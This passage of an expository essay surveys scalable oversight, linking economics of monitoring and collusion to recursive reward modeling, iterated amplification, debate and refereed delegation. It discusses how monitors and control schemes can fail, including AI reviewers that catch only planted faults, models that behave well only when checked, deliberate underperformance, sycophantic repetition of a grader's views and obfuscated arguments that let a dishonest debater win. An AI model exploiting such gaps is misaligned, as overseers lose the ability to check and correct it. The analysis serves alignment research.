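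Letting employees write directly to the board would bypass intermediaries, but many firms discourage this. Friebel and Raith (2001), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, offer an explanation. A manager has a reason to hire weaker subordinates if he fears that capable ones will impress his own superiors. Blocking direct communication removes that threat but loses information. In their model, whether the channel should be open, closed or partly open depends on factors such as how easily the firm can monitor hiring. They cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9 percent had employees appraise their superiors.

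### Reporting what the superior already believes

Some superiors can judge a report only against their own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this gives employees a reason to conform to that opinion, even if nobody enjoys flattery. Suppose an engineer measures the thickness of a pipe wall, and her boss, who cannot see how carefully she works, pays a bonus when her figure is close to his rough estimate. If she doesn't know his estimate, the bonus gives her a reason to measure carefully, because a careful reading is more likely than a guess to be close to it. But if she measures 6 millimetres and has heard him say 8, she is more likely to get the bonus by reporting 7 or 8.

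The same bonus therefore encourages both effort and conformity. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. If the bonus stays, the boss may take the engineer's agreement as confirmation when she is partly repeating his error. AI models trained to please a grader can similarly learn to repeat the grader's views.

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz argue that a firm doesn't have to choose between getting an employee to work and getting truthful reports, because what they call an integrity contract can do both. If they are right, yes men are a sign of badly designed pay, though a firm still has to be able to write and enforce such a contract.

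Even an adviser who wants almost the same thing as the principal may shade the truth. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser recommends one of several projects to a principal who can also reject them all. They agree about the projects' merits, but only the principal benefits from rejecting them all. The adviser therefore leans towards projects that look good enough to win approval, even when another would be better for both. A division head might recommend new pumps because the board will readily approve them, although replacing the pipes would do more good.

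### Paying a monitor to find planted faults

A principal who distrusts a supervisor can hire someone to watch him, but then she has to trust that person. One answer is to check at random. Mookherjee describes a 1978 model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz in which each layer of supervisors monitors the layer below and the owner monitors only the top layer. Random checks keep everyone working, and the firm can add layers without limit. If employees know in advance when someone will watch them, they work only then, and the owner's time limits the firm's size. The model assumes that supervisors honestly report what they see.

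*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) considers a monitor whose effort and findings no one else can observe. In its opening example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to count the till each night and say whether it matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting either a match or a mismatch, he will report whichever earns the bonus without counting. With a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

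Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports a match. Suppose counting costs Bob $10 worth of effort, and Ann takes money on one night in ten. She pays $108 for a correct report of a mismatch and $12 for a correct report of a match.

| What Bob does | Average pay | Cost of effort | What he gains |
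|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | $21.60 | $10.00 | $11.60 |
| Always reports a match | $10.80 | $0 | $10.80 |
| Always reports a mismatch | $10.80 | $0 | $10.80 |

Bob does best by counting. If Ann paid the same amount for any correct answer, she would have to pay more than $100 a night to make counting worth his while, because he could be right nine times in ten without looking. Paying more for catching the rare mismatch costs her much less overall. If she takes money on only one night in a hundred, his average pay can stay the same, but the payment for catching a mismatch rises to $1,080. She can therefore make planted cases as rare as she likes only if there is no limit on what she can pay for each catch.

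Real thefts make this harder because Ann didn't plant them, so Bob earns nothing by reporting them. He will still report a theft if he cannot tell it from one of her tests and most mismatches are tests. But if Ann always takes a fifty-dollar note for her tests, he can earn $108 by reporting missing fifties and $12 by keeping quiet about everything else.

Rahman points out that similar tests are common. Airport security services add images of bombs to inspectors' X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed in images of known quality. He also extends the scheme to a three-person chain, in which an owner secretly tells a worker to slack off on some days and pays a monitor for correctly reporting whether the worker worked. But the worker can sell the answer to the monitor. Rahman acknowledges that his contract does not prevent this, so Tirole's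 problem remains.

He responds to the problem of every monitor needing another monitor by distinguishing two kinds of misconduct. If a monitor's misconduct would change his reports in some situation that the owner can arrange, she can discourage it with planted cases. If it would not change them in any situation, as when he puts his feet on the desk while counting the till, he still supplies the same information as an honest monitor, and the owner has no need to prevent it.

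### Guardians in a circle or a line

In his 2007 Nobel lecture, the economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who would guard the guards. He proposed that monitors could form a circle, in which B monitors A, C checks B's monitoring, and A checks C's. Everyone is then monitored without an endless chain of monitors.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, argues that arranging monitors in a circle invites collusion, because each monitor has some indirect control over the person watching him. He instead analyses a line, in which each monitor may accuse the previous one of making a false accusation, and any two neighbours can strike a deal. An investigation costs something and uncovers a false accusation with probability λ.

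A monitor's reward for exposing a colleague must be at least as large as the colleague's fine, or the colleague will pay him to keep quiet. But a large reward tempts the monitor to invent an accusation, so his fine for a false accusation must be larger than the reward. If everyone further along the line investigates honestly, that fine must be at least the reward divided by λ, and the next monitor's reward must match that fine.

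With λ at 0.8 and a first reward of $1,000, the second monitor's reward must be at least $1,250, the tenth's about $7,500 and the twentieth's about $69,000. Few cases would ever reach a twentieth monitor, but the earlier ones behave only if the promise of payment is believable. Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in a collusion-free line investigates honestly. The proof assumes that monitors care only about material rewards. Strulovici takes the result as a sign of how much institutions depend on people who behave ethically even when it doesn't pay.

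Many principals cannot adjust payments this finely. Voters, for example, can do little more than keep or dismiss the person at the top. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, model a chain in which every overseer has only this choice about the person below. They leave out collusion and find that two overseers can serve the principal better than none, partly because the second gives the first a reason to investigate. Extra information can do harm, however, because no overseer investigates if they all learn whether a policy succeeded before deciding whom to keep. Each can keep the person below after a success and dismiss that person after a failure, even if the result was due to luck.

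### When the principal cannot judge the work

Ann doesn't need to know how to count a till, because she knows whether she took the money. Similarly, a person may be able to plant a fault in a program she couldn't review as a whole, then see whether an AI reviewer reports it. Rahman's method can therefore work for a principal who can't judge ordinary output, as long as she knows the answer in the planted cases.

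However, she can plant only faults she can devise. A reviewer that finds those and ignores subtler ones earns the full reward, so the argument that undetectable misconduct is harmless no longer holds. She could ask a more capable model to devise harder faults, but then she would have to rely on that model's report of what it had planted. Rewards also can't give a reviewer skill it lacks. The monitor in Rahman's example always sees what the worker did if he makes the effort, but an AI reviewer may make the effort and still miss the fault.

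Tirole's remedy of paying for proof works only if the principal can recognise proof. If a plausible technical argument is enough to satisfy her, the supervisor can forge evidence as well as hide it, as in the factory with the faulty parts. She would then have to base his pay on some later outcome, and for a program with a rarely triggered fault, that outcome might be an accident. Crawford and Sobel's board knows the direction and size of its manager's bias, but a person who doesn't know what an AI model is inclined to conceal cannot tell how much to discount its reports.

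Promises and rewards may be easier to arrange with AI models than with employees, because a developer sets the training score directly and has no wage bill to limit it. But a very large score for a planted fault has little effect on training if the model almost never encounters one, and it is uncertain whether training makes a model want a high score the way Bob wants money. In Strulovici's calculation, the required reward also rises as the work gets harder to check. If each investigator has only a one-in-ten chance of uncovering a false accusation, the reward grows tenfold at every step.

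## Recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification

Two proposals from 2018 are meant to improve a person's ability to judge work by giving her AI assistants trained on easier tasks. Both start with tasks that people can judge unaided and move to harder ones in stages.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that writes fantasy novels. Scoring its output is slow and expensive because somebody has to read each book. A second model could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar, tracing how the characters develop and commenting on the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The training then goes in steps:

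1. People judge plot summaries and similar reports. The developer trains a reward model on their judgments and uses it to train a helper, A₁.
2. A₁ writes reports on pairs of novels. A person reads the reports, looks up any pages she wants to see, and picks the better novel. Her choices train a second reward model, which trains the novelist, A₂.
3. A₂ helps her judge something harder still, such as a ten-volume series by A₃, and so on.

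At every step, model Aₖ₋₁ helps the person judge the work of model Aₖ. It can also help in other ways, such as solving a sub-problem or interpreting what happens inside Aₖ. The task of Aₖ₋₁ must be simpler and narrower than that of Aₖ. In practice, a developer might train all the models together, and they could be copies of one model.

The person stays the judge throughout, unlike in nested oversight, but she judges novels through reports she has no time to check. Researchers have since used a similar scheme to train a model that summarises whole books.

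### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with questions instead of finished work. Suppose someone has to decide whether a novel's ending follows from the earlier chapters, but can read only a few pages at a time. She splits the question into smaller ones: what happens in the ending, which earlier events it depends on, and whether those events happened as the ending requires. She gives each question to a copy of the current model and uses the answers to decide whether the ending follows.

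*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines this amplification step as a human H answering a question with access to a model M. In the next step, distillation, the developer trains the model to give on its own the answer that the person reached with the copies' help. The person then works with copies of the improved model, and the two steps alternate.

At first the model answers at random, so it is no help to the person. It starts by learning to answer questions she can settle herself, such as what happens on a single page. She can then combine answers about pages into an answer about a chapter, which the model learns to give in one step. Later she can combine answers about chapters into a verdict on the book. If she always asks five sub-questions, each further round multiplies the number of small judgments that one answer represents by five, but nobody has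 to make all those judgments separately. A second model can also learn to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, which saves her time.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model may solve the problem in a completely different way from the person. This makes it more efficient, but it also means her sub-questions are not a record of how the model reached its answer. The 2020 overview describes a variant with a separate check, in which the person and copies of the model inspect the model while it is changing.

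Leike and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification that trains by reward instead of imitation. Imitation trains a model to say what the assisted person would have said, whereas rewarding it for her approval can lead it to answers she would never have thought of, including bad ones that she happens to like.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems. One gives the model a rule for shuffling 64 items and asks where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after twenty shuffles, one can find its position after ten and then ask where ten more would take it. A short program that split the problems took the place of a human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It required 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the program for each problem, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions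 of solved examples.

These tests left out the hardest part. The program always had a correct way to split the question, and when it requested a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, it received the true answer. Every line of reasoning therefore ended in facts known to be true. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

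### The argument by induction

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for the first number, and that if it holds for any number it also holds for the next. The argument for both methods has the same form:

- People can judge the first model's work directly, so they can train it to be trustworthy.
- If one model is trustworthy, a person with its help can judge the next model well enough to make that one trustworthy too.
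- Every model in the sequence is therefore trustworthy.

Leike and colleagues offer this only on the condition that reward modeling works and errors don't build up without limit. The logic is valid, so the dispute is mostly about the second line, which requires several things to be true.

Recursive reward modeling requires that judging a result be easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip on a map that visits every town exactly once. Finding one can take extremely long, but checking a proposed route is quick. Peer reviewers likewise assess research they could not have done. One exception is a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer can be as hard as finding it, though Leike and colleagues think asking for an explanation makes judging easier again. Claims that something is absent are a harder exception. Nobody knows a quick general way to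 check that a map has no such round trip, and the claim that a program has no hidden fault is of the same kind.

The work also has to split into parts that the person and her helpers can judge, and those parts must cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novelist copies passages from other books, training may push it towards copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model list things to assess and another look for omissions.

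Training on good judgments must then produce a good model. Leike and colleagues warn that the goals a model seems to pursue can differ from what it was rewarded for, even if every reward was correct. This can happen, for example, if the model explored too few situations in training.

Finally, "trustworthy" has to mean the same thing at every step. If each model is only almost as trustworthy as the one before, the small losses can add up, and the argument doesn't show that the twentieth model is trustworthy.

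### Whether errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes cause larger ones in the next model. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the way the person uses her helpers. Suppose every answer needs two sub-answers, both of which have to be right, and each round of training adds a 1 percent chance of a new error. After d rounds:

accuracy = 0.99^(2ᵈ − 1)

Accuracy falls faster than in Laplace's line of witnesses because the number of places where an error can enter roughly doubles with each round. But the person can ask three copies each sub-question and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, the errors stop building up.

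| Rounds | One copy per sub-question | Majority of three independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% |
| 8 | 8% | 99% |

The majority vote keeps errors under control as long as each round adds less than about a 5 percent chance of a new error. Its weak point, as with any panel of AI reviewers, is the assumption that the copies err independently. If the three copies always err together, the right-hand column becomes identical to the middle one. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of different models and training some of them to look for mistakes. The person could also split the same question in two different ways and compare the results.

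The calculation also assumes that errors occur by chance, but training by reward can favour outputs that the evaluator wrongly rates highly. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari video games in which researchers trained a reward model, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new player from scratch. The player's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. A helper that misjudges one novel in a hundred may therefore misjudge most of the novels by an author trained to satisfy it. Leike and colleagues recommend that people keep giving feedback during training so that they can correct such errors as the model being trained finds them, but this works only for errors that people can recognise.

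The more recent *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, most of them from 2026, and suggests that AI systems that help to improve themselves need outside checks. Models improve most when something like a proof checker or a test suite can confirm their answers, and least when they rely on their own assessment. Almost all the surveyed work keeps a person auditing the results, so it offers little evidence about a long chain of models whose work nobody can check against the facts.

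### Work that does not split

A reader who checks each chapter of a detective novel separately may not notice that the murderer's alibi in chapter three makes the confession in chapter thirty impossible. Someone has to think of comparing the two chapters to find the contradiction. Similarly, someone who tests each part of a program separately may miss a failure that occurs only when the parts are combined.

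Christiano and colleagues reply that the split need not be efficient. If ten copies working together do only slightly better than one, the model still has something to learn from. In their example, a person choosing between two designs for a city's transit system could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk, then divide usefulness into questions about particular routes and groups of riders. They add that organisations routinely do things no individual could, and argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because training gives them no purpose except answering the question. Prendergast's yes men, who have counterparts among AI models, are a reason to doubt that copies would be easier to coordinate.

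The reply deals with wasted effort better than with missing understanding. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers who have to evaluate a new result in string theory. He doubts they could do it, even if someone broke the job into many small tasks and AI models debated the relevant points for them. Human physicists might be in the same position when evaluating string theory by a much more capable AI. How far a task can be split probably has to be settled field by field, and success on shuffling problems is weak evidence about physics.

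### Handing alignment research to AI

The most consequential proposed use of these methods is alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If AI could do this research, people might not need to work out themselves how to control systems far more capable than humans, but they would have to know whether the research was good.

In his 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the plan fails at this point because a confused client cannot tell a good expert from a bad one. He draws on a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Such a client finds an expert who hides the problem more helpful than one who explains it, because the explanation sounds like obstruction. Hiring more experts, or more capable ones, does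 not fix the client's ignorance.

Wentworth adds that the client also doesn't notice the failure. Developers usually improve a product by finding and fixing its faults, but they can't do that if nobody can see them. This objection applies to the first line of the induction. A person who cannot recognise good help with a hard problem cannot train a good helper for it, and later models inherit the mistake. Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even partial understanding to be useful.

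In an unsigned review that appears with the essay, the reviewer replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, even a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else of the solution. But the reviewer accepts much of the objection. An AI might learn to explain its work well on topics that people can check, but people could not be sure whether it did the same on alignment.

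Everyday experience supports both sides. People buy phones they could not design and take medicines they could not test, because a phone that fails to make calls is obviously broken and because doctors and regulators check the medicine for them. These customers rely on an anchor or on a second expert whom the seller does not control. Alignment research on systems more capable than people may have neither. Its failures might become visible only after someone has used the system, and the only experts able to review it might be other AI models.

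Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful, partly because his goal is more modest. He wants AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, not research beyond human understanding. He also distinguishes this goal from a hand-off, in which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. People could still review the work of a very capable AI researcher.

A reader can judge a piece of work by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. For example, someone might trust a physics textbook because of who wrote and reviewed it. Similarly, a developer might train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems people can't check. But the test provides no such evidence if the AI behaves well only when it expects to be checked.

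Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or check with mathematics. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to deceive and see whether a new method detects it. He worries more about conceptual research, where experts can only think about an argument and often disagree. His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the tools for judging the rest. He admits that mistakes could do more harm than in other fields. A company can try again if a flawed idea spoils its attempt to build a more capable model, but it may not get a second chance if it relies on a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe. A reader's reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that alignment may be harder to automate than capabilities, because progress in capabilities eventually shows up in revenue or in the output of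 chips and electricity, whereas only fallible human judgment can assess alignment.

Some researchers defend even a full hand-off, arguing that AI systems should be compared with people, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve things they haven't read. On this view, a developer should hand over once AI systems are both more capable and more trustworthy than the research staff they replace. Capability is easier to test than trustworthiness. A developer could remove a year of published research from a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results, but the evidence for trustworthiness comes from tests that are shorter and simpler than the job.

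The defenders fill this gap with another induction. They argue that AI systems that start out as careful as human researchers will test themselves and their successors as carefully as people would, so the successors will be equally careful. This holds only if the AI systems' failures are no more alike than those of a human staff. A bad argument that persuades one copy of a model may persuade all of them, while a mixed group of people might include someone who objects. Even if the induction holds, it shows only that replacing people with equally careful AI adds no risk, not that either would succeed.

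### Trusting a successor as strong as oneself

Mathematicians have studied a strict version of the inductive step, in which each system must prove that its successor is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines how an agent can trust that a chain of similar successors, each approved by the one before, will keep its goals. Such agents are called "tiling" because they repeat like a pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward approach is blocked by a theorem of logic.

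Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building agent B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. A cannot list everything B will ever do, so it needs a general guarantee. For every action:

if T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe

Although A already relies on T for its own actions, it cannot prove this guarantee for every action without making its proofs worthless. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that a system like T can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. If A could prove the guarantee for every action, it could therefore also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

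A can still approve B if A uses stronger axioms, such as T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. But B has only T, so it can approve only a successor with even weaker axioms. Each generation can prove less than the last, whereas a chain of AI overseers is supposed to grow more capable.

The theorem applies to agents that demand proof, but developers trust a model because of tests, and a trained model does not derive its actions from axioms. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle disappears for agents that reason with probabilities, and it sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. The theorem therefore means a model cannot prove once and for all, using only the reasoning it shares with its successors, that this reasoning will never lead them astray, but it does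 not show that recursive reward modeling fails.

### What a less discerning judge can certify

A different limit applies even when no one demands proof. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes each person or AI by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups that the person or AI cannot tell apart from within. The person or AI must reach the same conclusion about every input in a group. One partition is sharper than another if it draws all the same distinctions and some more.

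In Mahran's example, a judge marks solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, which makes twenty kinds of solution. A judge who reads only the final digit can distinguish only ten. A model that also follows the reasoning can behave exactly like one that doesn't, so this judge can't tell the two apart. But a model that can't distinguish 3 from 8 must answer both in the same way, and the judge will catch it after trying both. Tests can therefore show that a model draws at least as many distinctions as the judge, but not that it draws no more.

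Mahran then asks the reverse question of what a less discerning party can learn about a sharper supervisor. The person in recursive reward modeling is in the same position with her helper, although she formally supervises it. Suppose she reads only final digits and the helper says it can judge the reasoning. If it calls one solution valid and another flawed, though both end in 7, she learns that it sees some difference she doesn't. But a helper that had every label backwards would look the same to her. Mahran concludes that a supervised party cannot verify that its supervisor is adequate on such cases. A third judge might be able to, but someone would then have to certify that judge.

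The theory shows what a model could hide, but not what training makes it hide. It also assumes that the model has no memory between questions and that each difference is either perfectly clear to judges or invisible to them. In practice, some differences are only partly clear, and nobody can try every pair of inputs. The limits on detecting hidden ability apply only to tests of behaviour. Mahran cites experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the internal numbers of models instructed to underperform. The models' scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and test, revealing ability that their answers had concealed.

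The most important exception for amplification is that the limit holds only for a fixed set of inputs. Mahran notes that two solutions placed side by side count as a new input, and a judge may be able to tell them apart this way even if she could not when she saw them separately. Likewise, a helper can point out that line four of a solution divides by zero, which the judge can check even though she might never have found that line herself. Recursive reward modeling depends on turning differences she cannot see into ones she can. But the helper chooses which lines to show her, and she learns nothing about the flaws it leaves out.

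## Debate and the checking of long computations

If the person in recursive reward modeling has two helpers with opposite interests, each has a reason to show her what the other left out. Computer scientists had worked out a precise version of this idea for checking computations before anyone proposed it for AI models.

### Two servers and one disputed step

Suppose a company wants the total of a million pipe readings and sends the job to two servers run by other firms, which return different totals. To find out which is right without adding up a million numbers itself, the company asks each server for its running total after the first 500,000 readings. If these match, the servers diverged in the second half, and otherwise they diverged in the first. The company then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Twenty halvings are enough to reach a single reading, because 2²⁰ is just over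 a million. The servers agree on the running total before that reading and disagree on the total after it, so the company can add that one number and learn which server is wrong.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum extended this to any function that a computer can calculate efficiently in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). In their method, called refereed delegation, the company is the referee. In a general computation, the whole state of the machine takes the place of the running total. That state may fill gigabytes, so the servers send a hash of it, a short fingerprint calculated from the state. The hashes have to be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash. Otherwise a dishonest server could commit to one state and later substitute another. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a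 prototype that checked ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

Refereed delegation gives the right answer as long as one server is honest. The honest server's states are right at every step, so any state on which the two servers agree is also right. The disputed step therefore starts from a correct state, and when the referee carries it out, the result matches the honest server's. A dishonest server can choose which step to falsify, but it has to falsify at least one, because it starts from the right input and ends with the wrong answer. The method also works with more servers, even if 99 out of 100 conspire to give a wrong answer, which would defeat a majority vote.

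If both servers return the same wrong total, there is no dispute and the company accepts it. This could happen without collusion if both servers run the same faulty software. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that if the servers return different wrong totals, the company exposes one server and accepts the other's wrong answer. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes payments that give two self-interested servers a reason to answer honestly, but a private deal between them could bring back the collusion that Tirole described.

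Refereed delegation also checks only the calculation. If the crew's gauge read a millimetre too thick, both servers will add up the million readings correctly and still get the wrong total.

The method is used commercially. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of the protocols is used in an application where the servers compete with one another. Some blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, use a similar halving game. *Specular* (2022) describes how one party posts the result of a computation, and the result stands unless somebody contests it within a fixed period. This arrangement requires at least one honest party who is watching and can respond in time.

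Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. Honest servers can disagree on these tasks because computers round their numbers, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. The researchers wrote software that makes every chip add in the same order, which made a language model with about a billion parameters roughly 60 percent slower to run or train. The referee then has to repeat only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

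### From servers to debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest for training AI models, with a person as the referee:

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The person reads the debate and decides which model told her the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

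"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person deciding where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the point on which the opponent's case depends instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. The debate ends when a debater has no reply that would change the person's mind. A debater can lose because of a single flaw, even after making many good points.

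The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and researchers have since tested it with human and AI judges.

To see how much a judge could gain in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program H that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question q, they compared what the judge can settle with different kinds of help:

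- Without help, it can settle questions that H(q) answers directly.
- With one debater, it can settle questions where the answer is yes exactly when some piece of evidence x makes H(q, x) accept. These form the class NP.
- With one statement from each debater, it can settle questions where the answer is yes exactly when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

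For example, suppose a debater called Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. She has to say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent Bob points out a wrong one. They split that range in the same way, and after about twenty rounds Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. A debate about the primes below a 100-digit number would take only about 330 rounds, although no computer could test all those numbers one by one.

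But in every round Bob has to know which of Alice's figures is wrong, and with a 100-digit limit that would take an impossible amount of counting. The theorem assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move, and it puts no limit on their computing power.

With the same assumption, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. For a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then 3 more for the gate's value and its two inputs. The paper proves that for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input.

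Because the judge rules only on the disputed step, the verdict depends on very few judgments. A judge who gets that step wrong one time in ten gets the whole case wrong one time in ten, although several judges could reduce the risk if their errors are independent. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may cling to a false statement she already believed, whatever the other debater tells her. Debate can make up for a judge's lack of competence, but someone still needs access to the facts. Irving and colleagues note that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

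Halving also fails when a process involves chance. A dishonest debater who simulates such a process can choose the random events so that each step looks ordinary but the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people, many of them about physics problems. The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block most of these. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

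One trick still worked after every change. The dishonest debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion. Both sides know from the conclusion that the argument must contain a mistake, but neither can say where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to find its prime factors. Quick tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who claims it has none picks a suitable number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false would be able to factor the number. They doubt that this would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. However, they found that debaters could construct less obvious versions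 for all the physics questions they were studying.

The method is general. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds substantial and has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way with another one. Eventually the debater is either defending a true claim or has made enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

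Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10 percent chance of finding the false one, and would need to check 950 for a 95 percent chance. She can't reject all arguments of this kind, because an honest debater may also need 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent can then insist that there is a mistake somewhere. In both debates, the two sides disagree about whether the argument is probably sound, and nearly every step she checks is correct.

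Refereed delegation avoids this problem because the honest server has run the same computation and knows the correct state at every step. An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false for different reasons, and so be unable to answer the questions the opponent has divided it into.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the debaters' resources. This class is much smaller than PSPACE. It also leaves out much of what experts know, since long experience may justify an expert's confidence in an answer even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano expect the same limit to affect iterated amplification, which also relies on dividing questions.

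A judge can safely check some long arguments by sampling their steps. If at least 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument must be false for its conclusion to fail, checking 59 steps at random would give the judge a 95 percent chance of catching a bad argument. Later versions of debate build on the difference between robust arguments like this one and fragile arguments, in which a single false step can overturn the conclusion.

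### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a method that prevents a dishonest debater from hiding a mistake in steps that nobody has worked out. One debater, Alice, must write out a complete argument, detailed enough that a person with unlimited patience could check every step. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Bob can find the mistake with about as much effort as the task itself takes, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

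A single prover could not offer this guarantee for tasks that depend on human judgment. Interactive proofs let one untrusted prover convince a weak verifier, but they apply only to tasks with exact mathematical definitions. The main theorems about them become false when a computation can query a black box, such as a person's opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again.

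They illustrate the method with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to leave out studies with clear flaws, so for each study she predicts what share of human raters would find one. If she predicts 75 percent for a study and Bob objects, real raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent. Raters don't have to judge the other studies.

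Small errors in such predictions can add up, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. The limit is a number K, and for any question:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any single judgment

If a conclusion needs 1,000 judgments to come out right, K can be about 1,000. The number of human judgments needed to settle a dispute grows with K², so checking every step of a fragile argument would take fewer judgments. Even when K is 1, the published procedure requires roughly 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. The result shows that the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the argument, but the procedure is not practical.

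Alice bears the larger burden, because a model that writes a program would also have to explain why every part of it works, in terms a person could follow. Some correct work may have no such explanation of manageable length. The theory also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit may overestimate their ability. After training, the developer trusts Alice's answer without asking a person, as long as Bob raises no objection. A mistake that both models overlook therefore goes undetected, as a fault can when two servers run the same software.

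### Asking the critic for probabilities

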